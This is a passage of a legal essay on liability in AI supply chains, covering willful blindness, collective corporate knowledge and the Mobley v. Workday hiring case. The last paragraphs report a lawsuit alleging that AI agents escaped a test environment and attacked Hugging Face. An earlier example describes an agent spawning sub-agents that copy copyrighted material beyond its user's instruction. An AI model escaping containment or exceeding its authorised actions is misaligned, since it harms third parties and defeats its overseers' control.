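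The same study finds that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe once the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted it. So strict liability can improve care overall even if some companies escape it. But the result depends on that adjustment, and the effect varied with firm size.

### What carries over to AI

The experiments make it plausible that people in an AI supply chain would delegate to avoid blame, or go along with a harm they think they cannot prevent, but they do not show how large these effects would be. Losing four points in the Zurich experiment cost a student 12 francs, while an employer might lose a lawsuit. Larger stakes could make people more careful, or more determined to find someone else to blame. Companies also have lawyers and auditors, who may notice a risk that one student would ignore, or help the company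 avoid paying for any resulting harm.

Participants also knew who had made each choice, except in the mouse experiment, where they decided without seeing what others did. An applicant rejected by ranking software, however, may not know that a vendor exists. Blame in a real chain could therefore shift more easily than it did in Zurich, though a lawsuit might later reveal the vendor's role and shift some of the blame back to it.

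The company studies involve large sums, but they come from industries that handle toxic substances, where cleaning up a landfill can cost millions of dollars long after a plant has closed. By contrast, the vendor of ranking software may still be in business when applicants sue. But a new company needs much less capital to sell software built on someone else's model than to run a chemical plant, so it may be easier to put risky AI work into a firm with few assets.

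Another difference is that a parent company owns its subsidiary and can directly cut its safety budget, whereas a model developer usually does not own the vendors that use its model. The comparison holds best for the effect of limiting a company's possible losses. The liability cap in a vendor's contract and a subsidiary's small bank balance both mean that, beyond a certain point, additional harm costs the company nothing more. The Bestfoods evidence suggests that some companies respond by doing less to prevent harm, though a cap between two companies does not stop victims from suing either of them.

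None of these studies measures safety spending along an AI supply chain. A direct test would compare what developers, vendors and employers spent on safety before and after a change in liability law that affected only some of them. If companies kept their budgets secret, a researcher could count the tests they ran and the faults they fixed, much as Akey and Appel counted changes to production processes. The researcher would need these figures from every company in the chain, because a vendor that cuts its testing may have persuaded the employer to do more.

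## Willful blindness and what a company can be said to know

A vendor may have a reason to skip even a test that costs almost nothing, because some laws make a company liable only if it knew about a danger, and testing could give it that knowledge. But under the doctrine of *willful blindness*, someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact she believes is probably true can count as knowing it. American courts developed the doctrine largely in criminal cases against individuals, such as drug couriers. It fits companies less well, because a company's knowledge is spread across its staff and, increasingly, its software.

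### The courier who did not look

A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered to sell marijuana to Charles Jewell and a friend. When they declined, he offered $100 to anyone who would drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it didn't sound right to him, but Jewell accepted. Jewell checked the glove box, the trunk and under the front seat. He noticed an empty space in the trunk but did not investigate it. At the border, customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the trunk.

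In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a conviction under a law that punished only people who "knowingly" imported drugs. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he did not actually know about the marijuana, provided that his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not absolutely certain of.

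The court based its second reason on the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute drafted by American legal scholars. Under the code, a person knows a fact if she is "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless she actually believes it is not so.

Four judges of the Ninth Circuit dissented, led by Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court. Kennedy accepted the code's definition but pointed out that nobody had told the jurors that Jewell must have thought drugs highly probable, or that they must acquit him if he really believed there were none. He gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may intend to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent because he has no reason to suspect drugs. Kennedy also objected that the instruction let the jury convict a man who was truly ignorant, when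 the law required knowledge.

Kennedy was outvoted, but the Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, reflects much of his argument. It requires both that the defendant was aware of a high probability that drugs were present and that he deliberately avoided learning the truth. Jurors may not find knowledge if he actually believed there were no drugs, or was merely careless or foolish.

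### The copied deep fryer

The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine of willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. According to the opinion, a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha sold the copies to an American company, Sunbeam, which resold them in the United States, where SEB had a patent.

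Pentalpha had hired a lawyer to check for patents, but it did not tell him that its fryer was a copy, and he found none. The fryer it copied was made for sale abroad, and Pentalpha's chief executive, who held many US patents, knew that such products usually carry no US patent markings.

Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent. The Court held that willful blindness was enough, provided the defendant believes there is a high probability that the fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. It rejected the lower court's weaker test, which required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. Pentalpha still lost, because the justices could think of no reason to withhold information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*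 notes that the Court had never before held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

The case resembles one that could arise in an AI supply chain, because it concerned what a supplier must know to be liable for what its customers do. The vendor of the ranking software could repeat Pentalpha's trick by hiring an outside auditor and not telling the auditor that it had instructed the model to score "steady recent experience". The auditor's favourable report would then be evidence against the vendor.

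It is less clear whether a vendor that never tests has taken a "deliberate action". Simons (2022) criticizes the Supreme Court for glossing over disagreement on this point. The Model Penal Code does not require deliberate avoidance at all. Simons thinks that *Heredia*, the Ninth Circuit's leading decision since *Jewell*, does not really require it either, although the court's model instruction lists it. A vendor that never schedules a test may therefore be safer than one that schedules a test and cancels it for fear of the result, because cancelling is plainly an action and never scheduling may not be.

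### One vendor in four states of mind

Willful blindness is a lesser fault than actual knowledge but a greater one than recklessness or negligence. The following table shows how each of the four would apply to the vendor, using the definitions in *Global-Tech*.

| State of mind | What it requires | What the vendor's product manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Knowing the fact | She tests matched applications, sees that a career gap lowers the score by 8 points, and keeps selling the software |
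| Willful blindness | Believing the fact highly probable and acting to avoid confirming it | Several customers complain that people with career gaps always rank low. She is almost sure they are right, and cancels the test that would settle it |
| Recklessness | Knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk | She thinks there is one chance in five that the software penalizes gaps, and releases it untested |
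| Negligence | Not knowing of a risk one should have known about | She never thinks about career gaps, though a competent maker of hiring software would have |

The accountant loses the same interviews in all four cases, but different laws apply. A law that requires only negligence covers all four, while a law against "knowingly" doing something normally covers only the first two. Congress can extend such a law further. The False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly submit false bills to the US government, counts reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge (D.C. Circuit, 2010).

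A willfully blind manager differs from a reckless one in how probable she thought the defect was. She may never have written that down, so a court has to infer it from what she did. Pentalpha's silence towards its lawyer was unusually good evidence of what it believed.

### Is deliberate ignorance as bad as knowledge?

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. Philosophers call this the *equal culpability thesis*, which is not obviously true. Dissenting in *Global-Tech*, Kennedy compared a lawyer who knowingly lets a client lie in court with a lawyer who avoids learning whether the client is lying. The second lawyer may be less blameworthy, perhaps depending on the reasons for not asking. Kennedy added that even if the two are equally bad, a court should not replace the word "knowledge" in a statute with something else.

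Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher, defends a narrower version of the thesis. In *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019), from his book, he asks what principle could allow courts to pretend that ignorant defendants knew. His answer depends on a duty to inform oneself reasonably before doing something risky. He argues that a willfully ignorant person who commits a prohibited act is at least as culpable as someone who commits it knowing the crucial fact, if her ignorance of that fact came from a serious enough breach of this duty.

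Sarch bases this on a general theory, outlined in a *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, in which people are culpable for showing insufficient regard for interests the law protects. The product manager who cancels the test shows insufficient regard both by selling software she thinks is probably harmful, which is at least reckless, and by refusing to find out whether it is. Sarch argues that these two faults together can make her as culpable as someone who knew the software was harmful.

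This version gives sensible results in many cases. The manager has no excuse for skipping a test that would take an afternoon when thousands of applicants depend on the score. But if the only way to test were to search applicants' private medical records, declining to test might be the decent thing to do.

One objection is that the willfully blind manager might have fixed the software if she had seen the result, while a manager who knows about the penalty and keeps selling has shown that the facts do not stop her. Someone who has to stay ignorant to carry on may care more about applicants than someone who doesn't. A defender of Sarch could reply that this is why the duty to investigate matters, since looking would have protected the applicants and she chose not to look. The reply shows that her failure was serious, but not that it was as serious as knowing, because there is no common scale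 on which to add recklessness to a failure to investigate and compare the total with knowledge.

The dispute matters most when a court decides how severely to punish someone. A legislature that wants companies to test their products does not need to settle the dispute. It could make deliberate ignorance a separate offence or stop requiring proof of knowledge.

### Why a vendor may prefer not to test

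Suppose a test costs $10,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a defect. The defect would cost $50,000 to repair, and would do $500,000 of harm if nobody repaired it. A vendor that tests, and repairs any defect it finds, spends $10,000 plus 20% of $50,000, or $20,000 on average. If it doesn't test, the expected harm is 20% of $500,000, or $100,000.

| Rule | Vendor's expected cost if it tests | Vendor's expected cost if it does not |
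|---|---|---|
| Liable only for defects it knew about | $20,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability | $20,000 | $100,000 |

Testing saves $80,000 overall, but under the knowledge rule it leaves the vendor $20,000 worse off. The rule gives the vendor a strong reason to repair a defect it has found, because a repair costs $50,000 and ignoring the defect would cost $500,000, but it also discourages the vendor from looking for defects in the first place.

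The willful blindness doctrine is supposed to remove this advantage. Let *q* be the chance that a court treats an untested defect as one the vendor knew about. Not testing costs the vendor *q* × $100,000 on average, so the vendor gains from testing only if *q* is above 20%. But the doctrine requires the vendor to believe that a defect is highly probable, and a vendor that sees one chance in five of a defect hardly believes that, so *q* may be close to zero.

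If the chance of a defect is *p*, testing is better than doing nothing when $10,000 + $50,000*p* is less than $500,000*p*, or when *p* is above about 2.2%. *Global-Tech* gives no figure for a "high probability". If it means more than 50%, there is a gap between 2.2% and 50% where the doctrine gives the vendor no reason to test. Above 80%, where the doctrine applies most clearly, the vendor would do better to make the repair without testing, if it can.

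In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) proposes narrowing this gap by also counting some reckless ignorance as knowledge. Sarch focuses mainly on lawyers and accountants, who have an incentive not to discover their clients' frauds. The existing doctrine covers people who consciously try to stay ignorant, but not those who recklessly let their ignorance continue. The vendor that suspects a 20% chance and does nothing is in much the same position.

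The economist Steven Shavell analysed the general problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). A company that pays for all the harm it causes has the right incentive to investigate, because it gets the full benefit of what it learns. Under a negligence rule, the incentive depends on what courts examine. If a court considers whether the vendor *should* have tested, it will compare a $10,000 test with $100,000 of expected harm and find the vendor careless. If it considers only whether the vendor responded reasonably to what it knew, the vendor can again avoid liability by remaining ignorant of the risk.

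Even when the law does not require proof that a company knew about a harm, the company's own findings can hurt its case. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing features that had harmed a young user. Domenica Lista, a corporate governance officer writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute, reports that internal documents showed Meta's executives knew the company's algorithms harmed adolescents. Such documents are relevant evidence that a jury should see, but another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to do the research.

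The arithmetic doesn't show how often vendors make this choice. A vendor may test because customers insist on results or because it wants the product to work. The knowledge rule matters most for defects like the career-gap penalty, which hurt people who are not customers and may never learn about them.

### Adding up what employees know

So far the vendor has been a single product manager, but in a real company the facts that matter may be spread across several employees. Courts disagree about whether to accept *collective knowledge*, the theory that a company knows the sum of what its employees know.

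The leading case in favour concerns James McDonough, a customer of the Bank of New England. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, he handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above that amount, and willful failure to report was a crime. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a subpoena.

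The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers charged with helping to hide the withdrawals.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank argued on appeal that the jury instruction allowed a conviction merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit rejected the argument. It reasoned that large companies compartmentalize their knowledge, so a company should not be able to plead innocence on the ground that no single employee knew all the relevant facts.

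The ruling is narrower than it looks, for two reasons. First, the judge let the jury add up what different employees knew, but the jury also had to find that the bank acted willfully. That required either an employee who had willfully failed to report a withdrawal or "flagrant organizational indifference" by the bank to its duties. Second, the prosecution might have won without combining employees' knowledge, because there was good evidence that individuals knew. A teller testified that one of the head tellers realized the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer".

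The D.C. Circuit rejected pooling employees' knowledge in a case against SAIC, which advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials. SAIC had promised to have no conflicts of interest, but it also worked for companies in the recycling business. The trial judge had told the jury to treat the knowledge of all SAIC's employees as one pool. The jury found that SAIC had knowingly made false claims and set damages at almost $2 million, which the law tripled.

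The appeals court threw out that part of the verdict. Under the trial judge's instruction, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court thought the instruction would punish honest mistakes as fraud, and it quoted another appeals court's complaint about "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". It distinguished the Bank of New England case partly on the ground that the intent there had come from specific employees. That reading plays down the fact that the Bank of New England jury also had the option of finding organizational indifference.

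The objection is that adding up employees' knowledge invents a state of mind that nobody had. Suppose an engineer at the vendor knows that career gaps lower scores. A lawyer there knows that people who leave work to care for relatives are mostly women. A support agent knows that employers reject low scorers unread. None of them knows that the software is keeping qualified women out of jobs, and none has done anything blameworthy, but the First Circuit's approach would still treat the vendor as knowing about the harm.

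The D.C. Circuit offers a better way to deal with this vendor. If a company's structure prevented it from learning the truth, a plaintiff may be able to show that the company acted with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. A court would ask why the engineer's findings never reached the lawyer. The vendor might have forbidden engineers to write to the legal department, or nobody may have thought to pass the findings on. This approach blames the company for something it did, but the case is harder to prove because the plaintiff needs evidence of how the company shares information as well as what each person knew.

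The law on what a company can be said to know remains unsettled. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) notes that some US courts have accepted "collective scienter", which combines the states of mind of several employees. He sees it as a promising basis for holding companies liable for AI.

Adding up what people in a company know cannot solve the testing problem, however. The sum includes only facts that somebody has learned, so a vendor that never tests has no test findings to count. The sum also covers only one company, so the vendor's total leaves out whatever only the developer or the employer knows.

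### Companies that think with software

When software makes a company's decision, sometimes no employee has even part of the relevant knowledge. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues on Oxford Law Blogs that the law barely addresses such cases. Courts normally determine a company's state of mind by looking at its employees. That method doesn't work for software, which is not an employee and has no legally recognized state of mind. His example is a trading program that uses inside information without anyone intending it.

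Diamantis expects this to encourage carelessness. Safe software takes years to develop and test, and a company that can escape liability by automating a decision has a reason to do so before the software is ready. Unlike the vendor, which avoids liability by not learning a fact, such a company avoids it by having no person in a position to learn the fact.

The proposed solution borrows from the philosophy of mind. According to the *extended mind* thesis, a notebook or calculator that someone relies on heavily enough can be part of her mind. Diamantis applies this to companies. As Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* quotes the proposal, the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" what is on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide. The practical test is parity: a company that uses an algorithm to do an employee's job should have the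 same state of mind, in law, as a company whose employees behave in the same way. (Diamantis has separately proposed treating some algorithms as employees.)

Parity is appealing because a company would gain no legal advantage by replacing a recruiter with software. If a team of recruiters had marked down carers for two years, a court might well infer that the employer knew. But a server can hold millions of documents that nobody has reason to read, and it would be odd to say that a company knows every sentence in them. The proposal is also harder to apply in a supply chain. The ranking software does the recruiter's job, so it would seem to extend the employer's mind, although the employer is the company least able to see how the scoring works. The model runs on the developer's servers and follows the vendor's instruction, so the developer and the vendor could each be said to be thinking with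 it too.

Petrin doubts that the gap is large, because someone can usually trace a harm to a company's failure in designing, testing, choosing or supervising the system, and existing law covers those failures. The two narrow exceptions Petrin finds are unforeseeable harms that occur although everyone took reasonable care, and offences that require specific knowledge or intent that nobody had. Diamantis's proposal mainly addresses the second exception, which Diamantis thinks covers many of the most important laws on corporate misconduct.

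Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues that a company's policies, procedures and practices embody its intentions and knowledge, a theory she calls *systems intentionality*. Under this theory, a court can ask what a system is set up to do without finding a person who intended it. Suppose the vendor's complaints system automatically closes any message about unfair scores, and the vendor has kept it that way for two years. Bant's approach would allow a court to treat the vendor as intending to ignore those complaints, even if the employee who designed the system has left.

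This avoids adding up pieces of knowledge that are each innocent on their own, because the system itself is the evidence. It works best when a company has deliberately adopted a procedure or kept it after seeing the results. Many systems, though, build up without anyone planning them. If the complaints filter came with software the vendor bought, and nobody had looked at the settings, it would be more natural to call the vendor negligent.

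### A formula for corporate knowledge

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to turn such ideas into a number. The starting point is that a company knows a fact if it can establish it quickly and reliably. Each procedure for establishing a fact, such as a database search followed by a check, gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + *T*/*τ*) × (1 − *ε*)

Here *T* is the expected time or cost of the procedure, *τ* is a reference time that depends on the context, and *ε* is the total error rate. If *ε*₁, *ε*₂ and *ε*₃ are the error rates for retrieving information, generating an answer and verifying it, then *ε* = 1 − (1 − *ε*₁)(1 − *ε*₂)(1 − *ε*₃). The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold *θ*.

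Suppose the vendor could test its software's scores on matched applications in one day, with a 5% chance of a retrieval error, no generation error and a 5% chance of a verification error. Then 1 − *ε* is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. With a reference time of ten days, the knowledge score is 0.91 × 0.90, or 0.82. This passes the 0.7 threshold Perrier uses in a simulation, so the vendor counts as knowing whether its software penalizes career gaps. With a reference time of one day, the vendor doesn't count as knowing, because the knowledge score is only 0.5 × 0.90, or 0.45.

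Perrier matches the scores to the legal categories:

- A company has *actual knowledge* if it ran a procedure that passes a high threshold, using cautious estimates of the error rates.
- It has *constructive knowledge*, meaning that it ought to have known, if it could have run such a procedure but didn't. Perrier's example is a company that never audits its hiring software for bias.
- It is *willfully blind* if it deliberately avoided a procedure that was almost free or almost certain to be right.
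- It is *reckless* if it relies on a procedure that its own records show to be unreliable, or never validates a high-stakes system at all.
- It is *negligent* if it can establish too few of the facts that matter, measured by an index of the weighted share that pass their thresholds.

"We couldn't have known" is a poor excuse if a reliable search would have taken two seconds. A court could reasonably ask for records of how long such a check takes and how often it is wrong.

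One weakness of the formula is that nobody has settled its thresholds or reference times, which can decide the outcome, as the career-gap example shows. Perrier's simulation, which compares a company that uses keyword search with one that uses a language model on 62 invented documents, shows this too. On two of the four questions, the keyword search found every document it needed and made no mistakes. But it took about six seconds, so it scored 0.63 and 0.62 and failed the threshold. Few judges would say that a company didn't know something because it took six seconds to look it up. The scores imply a reference time of about ten seconds, at which any search slower than 4.3 seconds fails, however accurate it is.

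The error formula also assumes that the three kinds of error are independent, but a language model that misreads a document may well repeat the mistake when it checks its own answer. Perrier acknowledges the assumption and suggests measuring the combined error directly when it doesn't hold.

A more basic problem is that the score measures how easily a company could find something out, but not whether it had reason to suspect it. Under *Global-Tech*, a company is willfully blind only if it believes the fact is highly probable. Perrier mentions this requirement but leaves it out of the formula. The vendor could run thousands of cheap, reliable tests for things nobody has ever suspected, and failing to run them doesn't make it willfully blind. The paper also sometimes confuses the reliability of a procedure with its result. In one example, a reliable monitoring system finds that a medical device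 fails twice as often as it should, and Perrier gives the system a low score because the device is unsafe. Under the formula, a fast and reliable system should score high whatever it finds.

The metric could even bring back the reward for ignorance. Buying a better search tool can only raise a company's score, so the company counts as knowing more. If knowledge brings liability, the company has a reason not to buy the tool. Perrier partly avoids this in an example where a bank is judged by the fraud-detection system that it could have built and its competitors already had. A company then gains less by keeping its old tools, but the court has to decide what the company should have bought, which is close to an ordinary negligence inquiry.

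### Directors who never ask

Company law addresses directors' ignorance more directly. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors have a duty to oversee the company. According to Lista's summary for ECGI, a board breaches this duty if it entirely fails to set up a reporting system for critical risks or consciously ignores the warnings that the system produces.

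The first part of the duty removes some of the advantage of not knowing, because *Caremark* makes the lack of any reporting system a breach in itself. If directors were liable only for ignoring warnings, they could protect themselves by making sure that none reached them. In the best-known recent case, shareholders' claims against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes settled for $237.5 million.

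Unfair scoring is plausibly a critical risk for the vendor, whose main product is a score that determines who gets interviews. The vendor's board should at least receive reports on complaints and tests. The employer's board has a weaker duty, because hiring software is a small part of most businesses. Petrin notes that courts have given directors almost no specific guidance on AI.

The duty is also narrow. A board that sets up a mediocre reporting system has not "entirely" failed, and Delaware courts generally require bad faith, so these cases are hard to win. Shareholders usually bring them on behalf of the company, which receives any money recovered. If the vendor's directors had to pay for never asking about career gaps, the money would go to the vendor, not the accountant.

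## When a company answers for its AI or its vendor's AI

Under *vicarious liability*, one party is liable for a wrong that another committed. An employer, for example, is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, whether or not its managers knew about them. The doctrine would be useful against a company that uses software to do a recruiter's job, but it covers only wrongs by employees and some other agents, and courts have not yet treated software as either.

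### Employees, contractors and software

An *agent* is someone who agrees to act for another party, the principal, under that party's control. An employee is an agent whose employer has the right to control how she does the work, not only what she delivers. For example, an employer can tell a recruiter which files to open and in what order. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) gives two reasons for making companies answer for their employees. A company controls its employees, so it is in the best position to correct them, and it benefits from what they do.

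An *independent contractor* delivers a result and chooses the method. If a company hires an electrical firm to rewire its office and a careless electrician injures a visitor, the visitor usually has to sue the electrical firm rather than the company, though there are exceptions, such as for unusually dangerous work. The vendor of the ranking software looks like a contractor, because it sells the same service to many employers and none of them tells it how to score applicants. In an ordinary negligence case, the employer would probably not be vicariously liable for the vendor's mistakes.

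Software is neither an employee nor a contractor. Petrin explains that the law generally allows only people and legal entities, such as companies, to be agents, and treats a program as an instrument that someone uses. Vicarious liability also requires an underlying wrong, such as a recruiter's carelessness. Software owes nobody a duty of care, so it can't commit a breach for which its owner would be vicariously liable.

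Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give an example in which everyone involved could escape liability. A user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a general, lawful instruction and could not supervise what followed, and the developer can argue that it made a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine what goal the system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and treat the findings as evidence about the people who built and used it.

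### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case on a vendor's liability avoids the problem by treating the vendor, rather than its software, as the agent.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, has a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software, and that all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

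The federal discrimination laws Mobley relied on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, according to Proskauer's *job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss*. He then also argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this argument that July in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The three laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that an outside company can be such an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She saw no reason to treat a company that does this with software differently from one that does it with staff.

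Workday would be liable for its own part in the discrimination, so this is not vicarious liability. The employers could also be liable, because delegating their hiring does not exempt them from the law.

Lin posed a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out every applicant who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, it seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable. The statute's definitions would then create the responsibility void, rather than anyone's ignorance.

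Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, and awareness of a harmful effect is not enough to show intent. The 
claims of *disparate impact* remained. These allege that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever anyone intended. They suit cases involving supply chains because the applicant does not have to prove what any company knew.

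The decision is one trial judge's ruling on Mobley's allegations, and it does not bind other courts. Petrin adds that it depends on the wording of discrimination statutes and may not extend to other kinds of harm. For example, a patient injured by a hospital's software could not rely on those statutes' definition of "employer".

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a *collective action*, which other applicants can choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no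 reason to keep people from hearing about the case. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

The 2026 rulings mostly kept the case going. An order of 6 March let the disparate-impact claims continue and allowed the applicants to rewrite some of their other claims. Heather Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on." On 22 June, Lin rejected Workday's argument that California law could not protect applicants in other states. The claim could go ahead because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters.

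The June ruling also preserved a claim that Workday's software uses indirect signs of disability, including gaps in employment history (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The accountant's complaint is nearly the same, except that her gap came from caring for her father. Workday says that it tests its products rigorously and that its technology uses only job qualifications.

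On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the applicants' request for a broader class action over race, sex, age and disability. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Lin will hear the class-action request on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

### The vendor's AI and the employer's settings

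Lin's rulings distinguish between what a vendor's AI does and the criteria an employer chooses itself. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent. The 2025 order applies the same reasoning to Workday, so the collective excludes applicants whom the software screened only on the employer's own criteria.

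In the hiring example, the decision would clearly be the employer's if it had told the software to reject anyone with an employment gap of more than a year. But the vendor's AI gave the accountant a low score and the recruiter saw the result, so responsibility for her case falls to the vendor, even though the employer chose the cut-off.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the employer and the vendor both contribute to a decision. Suppose the employer types "we value steady experience" into a settings box, and the vendor's AI decides how many points to deduct for a career gap. The same difficulty arises if software learns from an employer's past choices, as Mobley alleges one Workday feature does. (Workday says the feature only connects employers to other companies' tools.) Lin left open how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms.

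A vendor could respond by moving more choices into its customers' settings. That would help if customers understood the choices, but a small employer that accepts the defaults has not really chosen anything.

It is also unclear whether a model developer would count as an agent. Workday is the only defendant, and the order gives an email service as another example of a supplier that is not an agent. A developer that licenses a general-purpose model is further from the hiring decision than the vendor, but its model helps rank the applicants, which an email service does not do.

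### Who has the evidence

To prove disparate impact, the applicants need data on whom the software scored and how. Workday's servers hold such data, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday produce it. Parties to a federal lawsuit must hand over what is in their possession, custody or control. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Beeler found that the applicants had not shown that Workday controlled the data, because it had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand.

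Lin then asked for reconsideration of whether Workday at least *possessed* the data. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, reports that the answer in July was no. The data sits in separate, password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from entering freely.

The contracts do allow access under a court order. In 2025 Lin thought Workday could probably use this exception to identify people who should hear about the collective. A year later, the same exception was not enough to make Workday produce the data as evidence.

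So the applicants have to ask the employers for the data. According to Maatman and colleagues, some subpoenaed companies replied that the applicants should get it from Workday. Workday says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software and that the proposed classes involve hundreds of employers. Each employer may have too few records to reveal a pattern that would be obvious in the combined data. Workday also argues that the collective should be broken up, partly because there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined.

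The rule is defensible because applicants gave their personal details to an employer, and most people would not want a software supplier free to search them. But a court could protect privacy by ordering the employers to release records without names, and the applicants have already said they do not need names.

Beeler also ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to run their tests under a lawyer's direction to get the same protection. This gives vendors less reason to avoid testing for fear of what a court might learn, but it also lets the people best placed to know whether the software is fair withhold what they find.

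Beeler did order Workday to give the applicants one set of records, the reports it prepares for the government on the make-up of its workforce. These are useful because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

### Companies that blamed the AI

Workday blames its customers. Other companies have blamed the software, or the people who relied on it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after a death in his family. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ruled that the airline was as responsible for what its chatbot said as for the rest of its website. The passenger did not need to find out who had built the chatbot. The tribunal handles small claims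 and its decisions do not bind other courts, so the case matters mainly as an example.

A Munich court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users can check for themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities." Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the summaries if it holds.

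Companies sometimes win such cases. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI over an allegedly defamatory statement by ChatGPT. According to Petrin, courts have declined to hold developers strictly liable just for releasing a system that makes mistakes, and have looked at the company's warnings and the care it took. The Munich court rejected a similar argument. Neither court treated the AI as the responsible party, but they disagreed about how much responsibility a company can shift to its users by warning them.

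*Benavides v. Tesla* shows that a court can hold both the user and the manufacturer responsible. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, reached for a phone he had dropped and hit a parked car in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides. In 2025 a federal jury assigned about two-thirds of the fault to the driver and a third to Tesla, which said it would appeal. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, only the operator was convicted of a crime. A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can divide fault between a careless driver and a manufacturer whose design made his carelessness more dangerous.

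In one pending case, no driver, customer or vendor stands between the company and the alleged harm. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

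The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It therefore calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. The case has just begun.

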